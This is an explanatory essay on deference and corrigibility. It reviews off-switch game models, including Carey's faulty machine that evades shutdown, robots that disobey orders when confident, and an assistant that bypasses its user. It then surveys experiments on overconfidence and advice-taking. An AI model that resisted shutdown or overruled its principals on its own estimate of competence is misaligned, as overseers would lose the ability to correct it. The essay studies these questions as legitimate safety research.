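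The threshold of 0.6 is the robot's confidence in its plan. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, acting yields 2p − 1 and waiting yields a + p − 1, so it waits only if a is greater than p. (When p is below one half, its alternative to waiting is to switch itself off, and the threshold is 1 − p.) A robot that is 90% sure of its plan will not wait for anyone who is right less than 90% of the time. As with A and B, the robot can refuse to defer because it overrates itself or because it underrates the other. A robot that correctly rates the person at 80%, but wrongly puts its own plan at 90% instead of 60%, also acts and forgoes 0.2.

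Some real actions are only slightly good and others are very good, and people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore let U take any value and model the robot's beliefs about it as a normal distribution. The table shows what the robot gains by waiting when it expects the action to be worth 1. The error-prone person's estimate of the action's value is the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1.

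| Robot's uncertainty about U (standard deviation) | Gain from asking a flawless person | Gain from asking an error-prone person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| 1 | +0.08 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | +0.004 | −0.13 |

For the error-prone person, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues split the gain into two parts:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the robot's beliefs about U, π is the chance that she lets it act, and π′ is how steeply that chance rises with U. Pr(C) is the chance that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is the gain from her knowledge of U, and the second is the loss her overrides would cause if she made them at random. In the middle row of the table, the gain is 0.22 and the loss is 0.24, so asking her results in a net loss of 0.02.

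Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the normal distribution and allow any pattern of errors. They show that the robot needs only five numbers: the chance that the action is good (p₊), the average payoffs of good and bad actions (e₊ and e₋), and the chances that the person judges each correctly (r₊ and r₋). Writing p₋ for the chance that the action is bad, waiting beats acting if

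p₋ r₋ |e₋| > p₊ (1 − r₊) e₊,

that is, if the harm she prevents outweighs the benefit she blocks. (This follows from the proof. The rule as the paper prints it contains a slip, and would never favour acting.)

The formula shows how much the stakes matter. Suppose an action gains 1 with probability 0.95 and loses 10 with probability 0.05. The robot should wait for anyone who is right more than about 66% of the time. If the loss were the same size as the gain, it should wait only for someone who is right more than 95% of the time.

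Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that making a robot less sure of everything can make it more willing to wait, but also less useful. The robot creates the most value when its uncertainty matches its evidence, and a robot that is too unsure cannot pick out a good plan to propose. The loss in value grows with the number of plans it has to choose from. They also warn that, in their model, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. If it had another source of information about U, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

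### Robots that take orders

In the off-switch game, the person can only approve a plan or block it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who can order any action. In each round, the robot has several actions to choose from, and the person orders one of them. Each action has a list of features, and its value to her is a weighted sum of those features. Only she knows the weights, and she sometimes orders the wrong action. The robot estimates the weights from all her orders so far and takes the action that looks best for her under that estimate.

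A robot with a correct model of the person it serves never does worse on average than one that always obeys her, and it does better unless her orders are always the best ones. This advantage comes only from disobeying, so as the robot learns, it becomes more valuable and less obedient. Eventually it follows her orders only when they are optimal. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot gains from its independence in the long run, but it also learns more slowly because her orders are less informative.

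The advantage can turn into a loss if the robot's model of the person is wrong. Suppose a cleaning robot assumes that its owner cares only about speed and cost, and she orders a method that is slower and more expensive but quiet. No weighting of speed and cost could justify the order, so the robot treats it as a mistake and overrules her. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models lacked some of the person's features obeyed too little, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models contained extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still ended up with the full advantage. Designers who are unsure what people care about should include too many features rather than too few.

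A robot can also misjudge how often the person errs, and whether this matters depends on how it estimates the weights. One method picks the weights that make her past orders most likely. If the robot overestimates how often she errs, this method multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which does no harm because the ranking of actions stays the same. A second method, which would be best if the robot's model were correct, also uses the robot's prior beliefs about the weights. With this method, the same mistake makes the robot give her orders too little influence and rely too much on those beliefs.

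Milli and colleagues propose a test for whether a robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys for the first ten rounds and, for each order, calculates what it would have done if that order had been its only evidence. A robot with a complete model and the simpler method of estimation would have followed nearly every order. If the robot finds that it would often have disobeyed, it concludes that its model lacks something and keeps obeying. It treats disagreement as possible evidence against itself, unlike the A that was certain of its own accuracy. In simulations, this robot did better than the untested one when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

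### Errors that remove the reason to listen

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers a machine that is wrong about the possibilities it is uncertain between. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. The machine chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. One machine in ten has a sign error in its program that makes it value the −50 outcome at +54.

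A faulty machine expects to get at least 2 from the risky option whatever the person tells it, so her advice can't change its decision. The disaster occurs in 5% of cases, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Everything else the machine does can add at most 1.9, so no set of instructions would make it worth using. Adding an off switch does not help if the machine decides whether to respond to it. The machine is still unsure whether it will get 2 or 54, but it has no reason to stop in either case.

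The result changes if the designers build the machine to always shut down when told to. The person can ask for the safe option and order a shutdown if the machine starts to take the risky one. She then gets 1 from a sound machine and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

But the rule fails if the machine can avoid the point where she would press the switch, because a faulty machine will expect to gain by avoiding it. Carey tries two remedies. A large reward for shutting down makes sound machines shut down too, so they produce nothing. A reward equal to what the machine would have got by continuing makes it indifferent, so even a trivial side benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to cause the disaster again.

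Carey concludes that the theorems about the off-switch game are no substitute for a working switch. The theorems apply when the machine's model of human values is sound, but people most need the switch when that model is flawed. He would rather rely on one small module that engineers can verify than on the whole model. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether this kind of disobedience is a feature, as Milli and colleagues suggest, or a bug, as Carey suggests. Carey and Milli's group disagree less than this implies, because Milli and colleagues also want robots to err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

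### Information that only one side has

In the models so far, the person knows everything relevant about the action. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give the person and the machine each some information that the other lacks. They find that the machine can be right to bypass the person even when she makes no mistakes with the information she has.

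In their example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows what she gets if the code runs. If it doesn't run, she gets 0.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
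|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should refuse on version 1.0, where the code loses 1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it gains 2. This policy is worth 1 overall. Running the older code without asking, and asking only about the newer code, is worth 1.75. Running the older code risks a loss of at most 1, while asking about it would give up the gain of 3 on version 1.0. The assistant therefore bypasses her even though it hasn't underestimated her.

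Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make every decision without loss, even if neither knows all the facts. If one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can likewise make every decision without loss. In the example, an assistant that could say which code it had would leave every decision to her, and they would average 2.

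Between these extremes, a better-informed person does not always make the machine ask more. If she does not know which version she has, the best the pair can do is 0.5, which they achieve when the assistant always asks and she always says yes. Once she learns her version, always asking becomes worse than acting alone on the older code. Her approval was a formality when the assistant asked every time, so the number of questions a machine asks is a poor measure of how much control a person has.

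### Learning from a person's choices

A machine usually has to learn what a person wants from the choices she makes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds this step. The person first sends the machine a list of comparisons, such as which of two risotto recipes she prefers. The machine estimates her preferences from the list, then acts, does nothing or lets her decide. Her comparisons contain some random error, both in the list and when the machine lets her decide.

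Their results agree with those of the original game. If she makes errors, the machine will wait for her only if it is uncertain about what she wants. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 comparisons, a machine that kept only its single best estimate of her preferences never waited. Benavoli and colleagues therefore advise against building such machines from neural networks that give no measure of uncertainty. But the simulations used the single estimate as a stand-in for a neural network, and the outcome follows from the theory, because a machine that treats its estimate as certain calculates no benefit from waiting, only possible harm from her mistakes.

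They also find that a machine with no doubts will not consult even a flawless person if asking has any downside. A machine with some doubt may not ask either. In the bottom row of the earlier table, asking a flawless person gains only 0.004, so a machine that values her time at more than that will go ahead without asking.

A second paper by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describes how a machine can come to underrate someone who makes no errors. A person may be unable to compare two options, for example when one is safer, the other is cheaper, and she has no settled way to trade safety against cost. If the machine forces her to choose, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow, which makes her look unreliable to the machine.

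A machine can greatly underestimate a person's judgment if it ignores that she sometimes has no preference. Suppose she has a preference on half the questions and answers those correctly 90% of the time. On the rest, she chooses at random. If the machine asks her every question twice, she will repeat her answer 66% of the time. A machine that assumes she is equally reliable on every question will conclude that she is right 78% of the time. If it is 85% sure of its own plan, it will overrule her even on questions where she has a preference and is the better judge. The remedy is to let her answer that she cannot compare the options.

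### Why a better judge might still defer

In all these models, the machine defers because the person knows something it does not. People also defer to those who know less. For example, a surgeon knows far more medicine than his patient, but normally needs her consent to operate.

Part of the explanation fits the off-switch game. A violinist may refuse an operation that would relieve her pain but stiffen a finger. Her surgeon can better predict what the operation will do, but she can better judge whether she wants it. Her ignorance of anatomy would not justify overruling her on how much playing the violin matters to her.

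Consent also protects the patient when the surgeon overestimates his own judgement. A careless surgeon may be just as certain as a careful one that she will thank him later, and she often can't tell them apart. If surgeons could operate whenever they thought they knew best, the overconfident ones would override their patients most often. Requiring every surgeon to get consent prevents this, though some patients will refuse an operation and later regret it. Many people would add that the decision is hers by right, even if the surgeon would make a better one.

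Designers have similar reasons to want a corrigible machine, one that accepts correction even when it is the better judge. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes the danger of a machine that is not corrigible. If its makers unknowingly gave it the wrong goals, and it can prevent them from changing or disabling it, they cannot fix their mistake. The paper also notes that designers have to balance a machine's expected performance against their confidence that they will be able to shut it down.

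### Three designs compared

A designer can make a machine defer whenever it estimates that the person is the better judge, as in the off-switch game. She can instead make it always defer. Or she can make it defer on certain decisions, regardless of its estimate of the person's judgment, and let it decide the rest itself.

Suppose a machine makes 90 routine decisions, each worth +1 or −1, and 10 serious ones, each worth +10 or −10. Its plans are good 90% of the time on routine matters and 60% of the time on serious ones. The person is as reliable on serious matters as on routine ones. Under the limited rule, the machine defers only on the serious decisions. The table shows the average total for each design. A machine that never deferred would average 92 in the first four rows.

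| Situation | Defers by estimated competence | Always defers | Defers on serious decisions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right 80% of the time, and machine knows it | 112 | 103 | 112 |
| Person right 80%, machine believes 50% | 92 | 103 | 112 |
| Person right 50%, and machine knows it | 92 | 46 | 82 |
| Person right 50%, machine believes 80% | 82 | 46 | 82 |
| Person right 80%, and machine knows it, but its serious plans are good 30% of the time and it believes 90% | 32 | 73 | 82 |

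The machine that defers based on estimated competence does best when its estimates are correct. It loses 20 when it underrates a capable person and 10 when it overrates a poor one. If capable and poor judges are equally common, and it mistakes each for the other equally often, it beats the limited rule only if it misjudges fewer than one person in three. Its worst result is in the last row, where it judges the person correctly but overrates itself. This is a milder version of Carey's sign error, because the fault that makes the machine's plans dangerous also keeps it from asking.

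The machine that always defers does so whatever its estimate of the person. It does badly when she is a poor judge, and even when she is a capable one, it loses 9 by letting her block sound routine plans. Always deferring beats never deferring only if she is right more than about 74% of the time. These figures leave out the time she would spend on 100 decisions. Not every person should have the same authority, either. Milli and colleagues point out that a car should give up control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident.

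A fixed rule also has to work on a machine that would prefer not to follow it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that a machine that prefers its off switch to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and one that prefers the opposite will try to get someone to press it. He also proved that a machine discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes two possible solutions. Designers can adjust the machine's rewards so that it does not care whether someone shuts it down, which is the method Carey found fragile. They can also build a machine that plans as though shutdown would never happen, so it has no reason to guard against it.

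In the second of their papers, Benavoli and colleagues instead give the shutdown instruction "lexical priority". The machine first compares its options by whether they respect the instruction, and considers its task only to break ties, so no benefit to the task can justify evading a shutdown. If the person has told it to stay on, the same priority keeps it running. They argue that this solves Thornley's problem in theory, but acknowledge that such a priority would be hard for a machine to learn from examples of people's preferences. Two years earlier, *Human Control* (2023) had concluded that no known algorithm gave a system an incentive to accept correction across a range of plausible toy examples.

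The limited rule does well in the table because the designers correctly separated serious decisions from routine ones. If they missed half of the serious decisions, the rule would score 102 instead of 112 in the first two rows, and 57 instead of 82 in the last. Letting the machine sort the decisions would bring back the original problem, since a machine that overrates its plans is likely to class too many decisions as routine. Designers therefore need a boundary that people can check without relying on the machine, such as the amount of money involved or whether anyone can undo the action.

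Shutdown is a natural candidate for such a rule, because in the off-switch game a needless shutdown loses only the benefit of the action, while a needless order to act could do harm. But a car that stops dead in the fast lane may kill its passengers, so its designers would have to define shutdown as pulling over safely, which requires the car to judge where it is safe to stop.

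## Experiments on how people judge rivals and advisers

Experiments can show whether people misjudged an opponent, which a single fight cannot, because researchers can ask people what they expect before they act and then calculate what each choice was worth. Researchers have studied how people judge both rivals they have to beat and advisers they are free to ignore.

### Attacks in simulated crises

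Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2006), in *Overconfidence in Wargames*, had 200 people play the leaders of imaginary countries in a dispute over diamonds. Players could negotiate, build up their forces or attack. Before the game, each player predicted their rank among all the players. On average, men but not women ranked themselves too high. Players who ranked themselves higher were more likely to attack and tended to do worse in the game.

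The experimenters measured confidence but did not assign it, so they could not show that it caused the attacks. Some players may have predicted a high rank for themselves because they had already decided to fight. Players also predicted their rank among all players, so the predictions do not show whether an attacker underrated his opponent.

The players may also have been trying to win a game, whereas a real leader would look for the most suitable policy. In *Dead Certain*, Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) therefore gave 130 men at a Californian university written descriptions of three crises, including a hijacked airliner and a possible coup in Latin America. For each crisis, the men chose whether to make a concession, negotiate or use force, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely their choice was to succeed. Those who chose more aggressive options were more confident of success.

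We can't tell which of these men were overconfident, because the crises were invented and there was no true chance of success to compare their estimates with. Each man also rated only the option he had picked. Someone who believes that force works will both choose it and expect it to succeed, without having misjudged anyone. The two studies fit the theory that misplaced confidence leads to conflict, but neither measured what the players thought of their opponent's strength.

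### Entering a contest of skill

Economists have come closer by studying how people decide whether to compete for money. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Camerer and Lovallo (1999) ran a game in which participants repeatedly chose between keeping $10 and entering a market. Each market had room for two, four, six or eight successful entrants, who shared $50 according to rank. Entrants ranked lower lost the $10. Ranks were set by chance in half the rounds and by a quiz or a set of puzzles in the other half. Participants did not learn their ranks until the end.

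Participants also earned $1 each time they correctly forecast the number of entrants, which let the economists separate two mistakes. If a market has room for four, nine entrants break even as a group and eleven lose a total of $20. Someone who enters because he expects only six entrants has misjudged how many people will compete, but someone who expects eleven and still enters for the money must think he is better than most of them.

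More people entered, and profits were lower, when skill determined the ranks. Most entrants expected the group to lose money but thought they would make a profit themselves. Entry was highest in sessions where the invitation had mentioned that skill would affect earnings. People who thought they were good at trivia had volunteered, apparently without considering that their rivals had done so for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo called this oversight reference group neglect.

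The result has not held up well in a replication. Six of the original eight sessions contained only men. In *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Danková and Servátka (2019) repeated the experiment with 59 men and 59 women and found only very weak evidence that skill-based ranking lowered profits. Telling people in advance that skill would matter reduced entry. The women who volunteered for those sessions did worse than the men on the quiz, which was about sports and current events, and they sensibly entered less often. In a second experiment, Danková and Servátka replaced the quiz with adding numbers and found no sign of excess entry due to overconfidence.

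Even the original result has another possible explanation. The random rounds control for a general taste for risk, but some people may enjoy betting on their own knowledge more than betting on chance. They might enter a contest of skill even if they expected to lose money.

### Easy contests and hard ones

The choice of task may also explain why such experiments disagree. In *Overconfidence and underconfidence*, Moore and Cain (2007) varied the difficulty of the task that determined the ranks. People entered the competition too readily when the task was easy and too rarely when it was hard, as we would expect if they know more about their own performance than about others'.

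Cain, Moore and Haran (2015), in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, gave 160 people, in groups of 40, an easy quiz and a difficult one, each with ten maths and logic questions. Each quiz had its own prize, and participants chose which prize to compete for. The higher they ranked among the people who had chosen the same prize, the better their chance of winning it. One prize was $90 and the other $45, and the experimenters switched which quiz had the larger prize for half the participants.

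| | Easy quiz | Difficult quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 10 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Average guess about own score | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| Average guess about others' scores (implied) | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| People who chose to compete on it | 107 | 53 |
| Average expected winnings | $2.52 | $5.09 |

The participants underrated their rivals by about 1.4 points on the easy quiz and overrated them by about 1.1 on the difficult one. They made nearly the same mistakes about themselves, so on average they rated themselves relative to their rivals only 0.3 points too high on the easy quiz and 0.1 too low on the difficult one. Yet two-thirds of them competed on the easy quiz, and 74 of those 107 people would have had better prospects on the difficult one.

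On average, they expected 59% of people to choose the easy quiz, which was not far below the true figure. The size of the prize made little difference to how many people chose it. The share was 70% when the easy quiz had a $90 prize and 64% when it had a $45 prize. With the $45 prize, people who chose the easy quiz stood to win $1.76 on average, compared with $6.21 for those who chose the difficult quiz.

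Misjudging rivals can't be the whole explanation, because only 46% of participants chose the contest that was worth more according to their own estimates. They may have gone where they felt competent without working out what those estimates implied. In *What competition?*, Moore, Oesch and Zietsma found a similar habit outside the laboratory. Founders, and professionals who had considered founding a company but decided against it, explained their decisions mainly by their own competence or lack of it and paid little attention to the strength of the competition. Such explanations may differ from people's reasons at the time, but participants in an entry experiment showed the same pattern.

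People who look only at themselves can therefore underrate a strong rival without having a low opinion of him, because they have hardly thought about him.

### Whether repeated contests teach people about rivals

Rose and Windschitl (2008), in *How egocentrism and optimism change in response to feedback in repeated competitions*, tested whether people stop doing this with experience. In their first study, pairs of students competed at trivia over three rounds. Before each round, they estimated their chance of winning in each of ten new categories, half easy and half hard. Since each category had exactly one winner, the true chances had to average 50%. After playing some of the categories, some students saw both players' scores and others saw only their own.

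Across this and three further experiments, students became less overoptimistic about easy categories and less overpessimistic about hard ones as they gained experience, but only under restrictive conditions. Students who had learned to consider their rivals did not apply the lesson to new kinds of contest. Rose and Windschitl compare this with an earlier finding that bidders who had learned not to overpay in auctions against two rivals began overpaying again when they faced five.

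The feedback was also less informative than it seems, because a student who expects to win every easy category still wins about half of them. She would learn faster from how close the scores were. Losing four disputes out of five, as A does to B in the worked example, is a much clearer sign of having underrated an opponent. So people learn from outcomes more quickly when they have underrated someone much stronger than when they have underrated an equal, provided they face the stronger person often enough and survive the first few defeats.

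### How well people know their own ability

Some people who rank themselves above others are right. IESE Insight, a business school's magazine, cites a survey in which 93% of American drivers said they were more skilful than the average driver. If "average" means the median, at least 43% of the drivers surveyed were wrong, but up to 50% could have been right.

The psychologists Isabelle Engeler and Gerald Häubl looked only at people whose rankings were mistaken. They surveyed runners before a timed race and later compared each runner's forecast with the result. Neuroscience News' *Why Some People Overestimate Their Abilities While Others Underestimate* reports that runners who wrongly thought they were better than average had mostly misjudged their own times, while those who wrongly thought they were worse had mostly misjudged everyone else's. So in a race, at least, people underrate their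 rivals largely because they overrate themselves. This may not hold when people argue with a doctor, because runners can judge themselves by their past times and few patients have a comparable record.

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, the best-known study of self-assessment, Kruger and Dunning (1999) tested university students on humour, grammar and logic and asked them how they ranked. On average, those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. Those in the top quarter placed themselves somewhat too low. Kruger and Dunning argued that recognising a good answer takes much the same skill as giving one, so the least skilled cannot see how badly they are doing.

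In one of their follow-ups, students who had taken the grammar test came back and marked several tests by others. The best students raised their estimates of their own rank afterwards, but the weakest did not lower their estimates, even though they had just read answers better than their own. In another study, the weakest students rated themselves more accurately after a short lesson in logic, though by then they were also better at logic.

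Critics reply that much of the main pattern would appear even if the weak had no special blindness. Suppose everyone estimates their own rank by the same rule:

estimated percentile = 65 + 0.3 × (true percentile − 50) + random error.

The 65 reflects people's general tendency to think well of themselves, and the 0.3 reflects how little they know about their rank. People in the bottom quarter have an average true percentile of 12.5 but estimate 54 on average, so they overrate themselves by about 41 points. Those in the top quarter average 87.5 and estimate 76, so they underrate themselves by about 11, although both groups have the same limited insight. Some of the gap may not be a mistake, because the bottom quarter on any test includes people who had bad luck that day.

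Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) tested whether less intelligent people have less insight into their own intelligence in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is (Mostly) a Statistical Artefact*. They asked 929 people to rate their own intelligence and then gave them an intelligence test. When they split the sample into quarters, they found the usual Dunning-Kruger pattern. But if low scorers had less insight, their ratings should also have been more scattered than other people's and less dependent on their scores. They found neither. Ratings were weakly related to scores throughout the range.

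Their study may not apply to other skills, since rating your intelligence in general is different from guessing how many questions you just got right. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A Rational Model of the Dunning–Kruger Effect Supports Insensitivity to Evidence in Low Performers*, repeated the grammar and logic tests with thousands of people online. Their data better fitted a model in which low scorers are worse at telling whether an answer was right. Both groups accept that statistics alone can produce much of the original graph.

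The evidence still shows that people know little about how they rank and that low scorers overrate themselves on average, though the reason is disputed. Whatever the reason, someone at the 12th percentile who believes he is at the 54th will wrongly expect to outdo about 40 people in every 100. The remedy does depend on the reason. If he has ordinary insight and too little information, he should be able to correct his estimate from his own results, but if he also can't recognise a good answer, he needs someone else to mark his work.

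### Giving advice too little weight

An adviser's opinion costs nothing to consider, and people still use too little of it. In the usual experiment, a participant makes an estimate, sees someone else's and then gives a final answer. Psychologists measure the influence of the advice by

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first).

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked people to date historical events and found that they gave their own opinion much more weight than an adviser's. Someone who guesses 1800, hears 1840 from an adviser and settles on 1812 has moved 12 of the 40 years toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.3. Weights of about 0.3 are typical of this research. Giving advice less weight than its accuracy warrants is called advice discounting.

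How much you lose by habitually giving advice too little weight depends on how accurate the adviser is. If her errors are independent of yours and typically the same size, the best weight to give her answer is 0.5, which reduces your typical error by 29%. A weight of 0.3 reduces it by 24%, so you lose little. If her errors are still independent but typically half the size of yours, the best weight is 0.8, which reduces your error by 55%. A weight of 0.3 then reduces it by only 28%, about half of what is possible, while copying her answer outright would reduce it by 50%.

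People respond to an adviser's record. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that participants quickly formed opinions of their advisers, but a good reputation was easier to lose than to gain. A strong adviser who starts with an unlucky mistake may therefore have trouble recovering.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, found that people also gave advice less weight the further it was from their own opinion. This is reasonable if the adviser might be a crank, but harmful if the adviser is much better informed, because the advice is then most useful where the two disagree most. Participants who knew more about the subject had better reason to discount advice, and they did discount it more.

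A common explanation for why people discount advice is that they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. The experiments make this gap larger, since participants usually see the adviser's number without an argument for it. A patient can ask a doctor to explain their advice, so these results may exaggerate how much people discount advice in conversation.

### Treating an unequal partner as an equal

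*Equality Bias Impairs Collective Decision-Making Across Cultures* (Mahmoodi et al., 2015) reports an experiment on people who can talk to each other. Pairs in Denmark, Iran and China had to decide which of two brief displays contained a faint target. Each partner answered alone and stated their confidence, and if they disagreed, one of them decided for both. From these joint decisions, the researchers estimated how much weight each person gave the other's opinion and compared it with the weight that would have served the pair best.

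Partners gave each other's opinions nearly equal weight however different their abilities were, so the weaker partner relied too little on the stronger one, and the stronger relied too much on the weaker. The bias remained when the researchers showed both partners how well each was doing, and when they paid them for joint accuracy.

If A, who is right 70% of the time, and B, who is right 90% of the time, each win half their disputes at random, together they will be right 80% of the time. That is ten points worse than B would do alone but ten points better than A would, so the arrangement may look like a success to A.

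The partners may have given their opinions equal weight without believing they were equally good at the task. The weaker partner may have known who was better and taken a turn to avoid seeming rude or feeling useless. The stronger may have given way out of politeness. The researchers measured how much each opinion counted in the decision. This is what matters for the outcome, but it is only indirect evidence of what either partner believed. A dispute over a faint pattern on a screen also has lower stakes than one over a diagnosis.

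### Machine advisers: aversion and appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to use application data to predict how well business students would do, or to rank American states by their number of airline passengers. A statistical model did the same tasks. Only some participants saw the model's past forecasts alongside the correct answers. All then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own.

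The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's in every study, and on the airline task people's errors were nearly twice as large. But participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model more readily than in a person who made similar mistakes.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Algorithm Appreciation*. In one experiment, people guessed how much a person in a photograph weighed and then received advice. Everyone saw the same number, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others believed it came from people. They gave the advice a weight of about 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. Logg and colleagues found a similar preference for algorithmic advice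 when people forecast which songs would become popular and who would find whom attractive.

The two results are compatible, since Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail. They were also comparing it with other people, and their preference for it weakened when they had to choose between its estimate and their own. Even though they preferred the algorithm to other people, they gave it less than half the weight. Professional forecasters in national security gave it less weight than ordinary people did, which made them less accurate.

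Aversion is also easy to reduce, at least for forecasts of this kind. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and his colleagues found that participants were much more willing to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. People seemed to care more about having some control over the result than about how much they had. Their small adjustments reduced accuracy less than replacing the model with their own judgement would have.

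### Radiologists and an AI system

Reading chest X-rays, unlike forecasting students' grades, is a professional skill. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 180 radiologists estimate the probability of various diseases from X-rays. The experiment varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's predictions and whether they saw the patient's history. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, so its predictions should have helped.

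In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, showing radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident and made diagnoses worse when it was uncertain. Giving radiologists the patient's history, which the AI did not have, did help. Compared with an ideal reasoner who had the same information, the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it and their own reading were based on the same X-ray and were likely to share errors.

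These errors can have opposite effects. A radiologist who underrates the AI changes her assessment too little when it contradicts her. If she ignores the overlap between its information and hers, she becomes too confident when it agrees, and may change her assessment too much in response to a prediction that repeats what she has already seen. Telling her only to trust the AI more would correct the first error and make the second worse. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to a radiologist with AI assistance.

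The radiologists knew they were in an experiment, and their decisions affected no patients. They also had little time to learn the system's strengths, but radiologists who work with such a system for years may learn them.

### Chatbots as advisers

Language models give reasons as well as answers, so a lack of reasons can't explain why people discount their advice. Doctors may still make poor use of them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored about 16 points more than the doctors without it. Some of that gap reflects better prompting, because the researchers wrote the model's instructions carefully and gave it each case in full, while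 the doctors asked whatever they liked.

Bean and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap among the public in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. When given the descriptions directly, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, and did no better than people who used their usual sources.

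Failure to defer explains only part of this result. Users often left out important symptoms, so the models sometimes gave poor answers. But the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the conversations, about twice as often as their users reported one. They often listed it among several suggestions, and a user who could not tell which was right had no simple way to defer. The models in the study were also weaker than current ones, which might ask for the missing symptoms.

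Other experiments show people making mistakes because they followed a chatbot's advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases along with a language model's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted mistakes in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored about 73%, and the others about 85%. All 44 had completed a course on using AI, including how to check its output, and were free to ignore the recommendations.

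In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot, and did so on more than half of the puzzles. The researchers had secretly set it to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. Compared with people who had no chatbot, participants were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender".

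Whether surrender is a mistake depends on how often the chatbot is right. At those rates, people gain from having it if it is right more than 37.5% of the time. With one that is right 90% of the time, they would gain about 21 points on average. The researchers made the chatbot wrong far more often than a good one would be on such puzzles, so the experiment shows that people do not notice its errors, but it does not show that they rely on it too much in ordinary use. The doctors in Pakistan faced a similarly rigged adviser. In both studies, the people who copied a wrong answer might have been following a policy that usually worked.

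### When people defer too little and when too much

The difficulty of a task affects how people treat advisers as well as rivals. Gino and Moore (2007), in *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice*, had people guess strangers' weights from clear or blurred photographs. The adviser had seen the same photographs, so blurring made both guesses less reliable and gave people no reason to weigh the advice differently. But they gave it too little weight when the photograph was clear and too much when it was blurred. They seem to have considered how hard the task was for them without considering that it was as hard for the adviser. Contestants behave similarly when they stay out of a hard contest that is just as hard for everyone else.

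How much people defer also depends on whether they form an opinion before they hear the adviser's. In the standard advice experiments, they must commit to an estimate first, and they then stay close to it. Someone who asks a chatbot at once has no earlier estimate to defend. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared several ways of presenting an AI's recommendations about the nutrients in a meal. People copied fewer of the AI's mistakes when they had to decide first, wait for the recommendation or ask to see it than when it appeared at once with an explanation, but they liked these arrangements less. Committing first is not a general remedy, because it makes people resist good advice as well as bad.

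People often miss their own errors, though they may easily see an adviser's. People who watched the statistical model miss its targets turned against it, but the doctors given faulty recommendations had no correct answers to check against and kept following the advice. People will therefore defer too little to an adviser who is usually right but visibly wrong now and then, and too much to one whose mistakes look like good answers.

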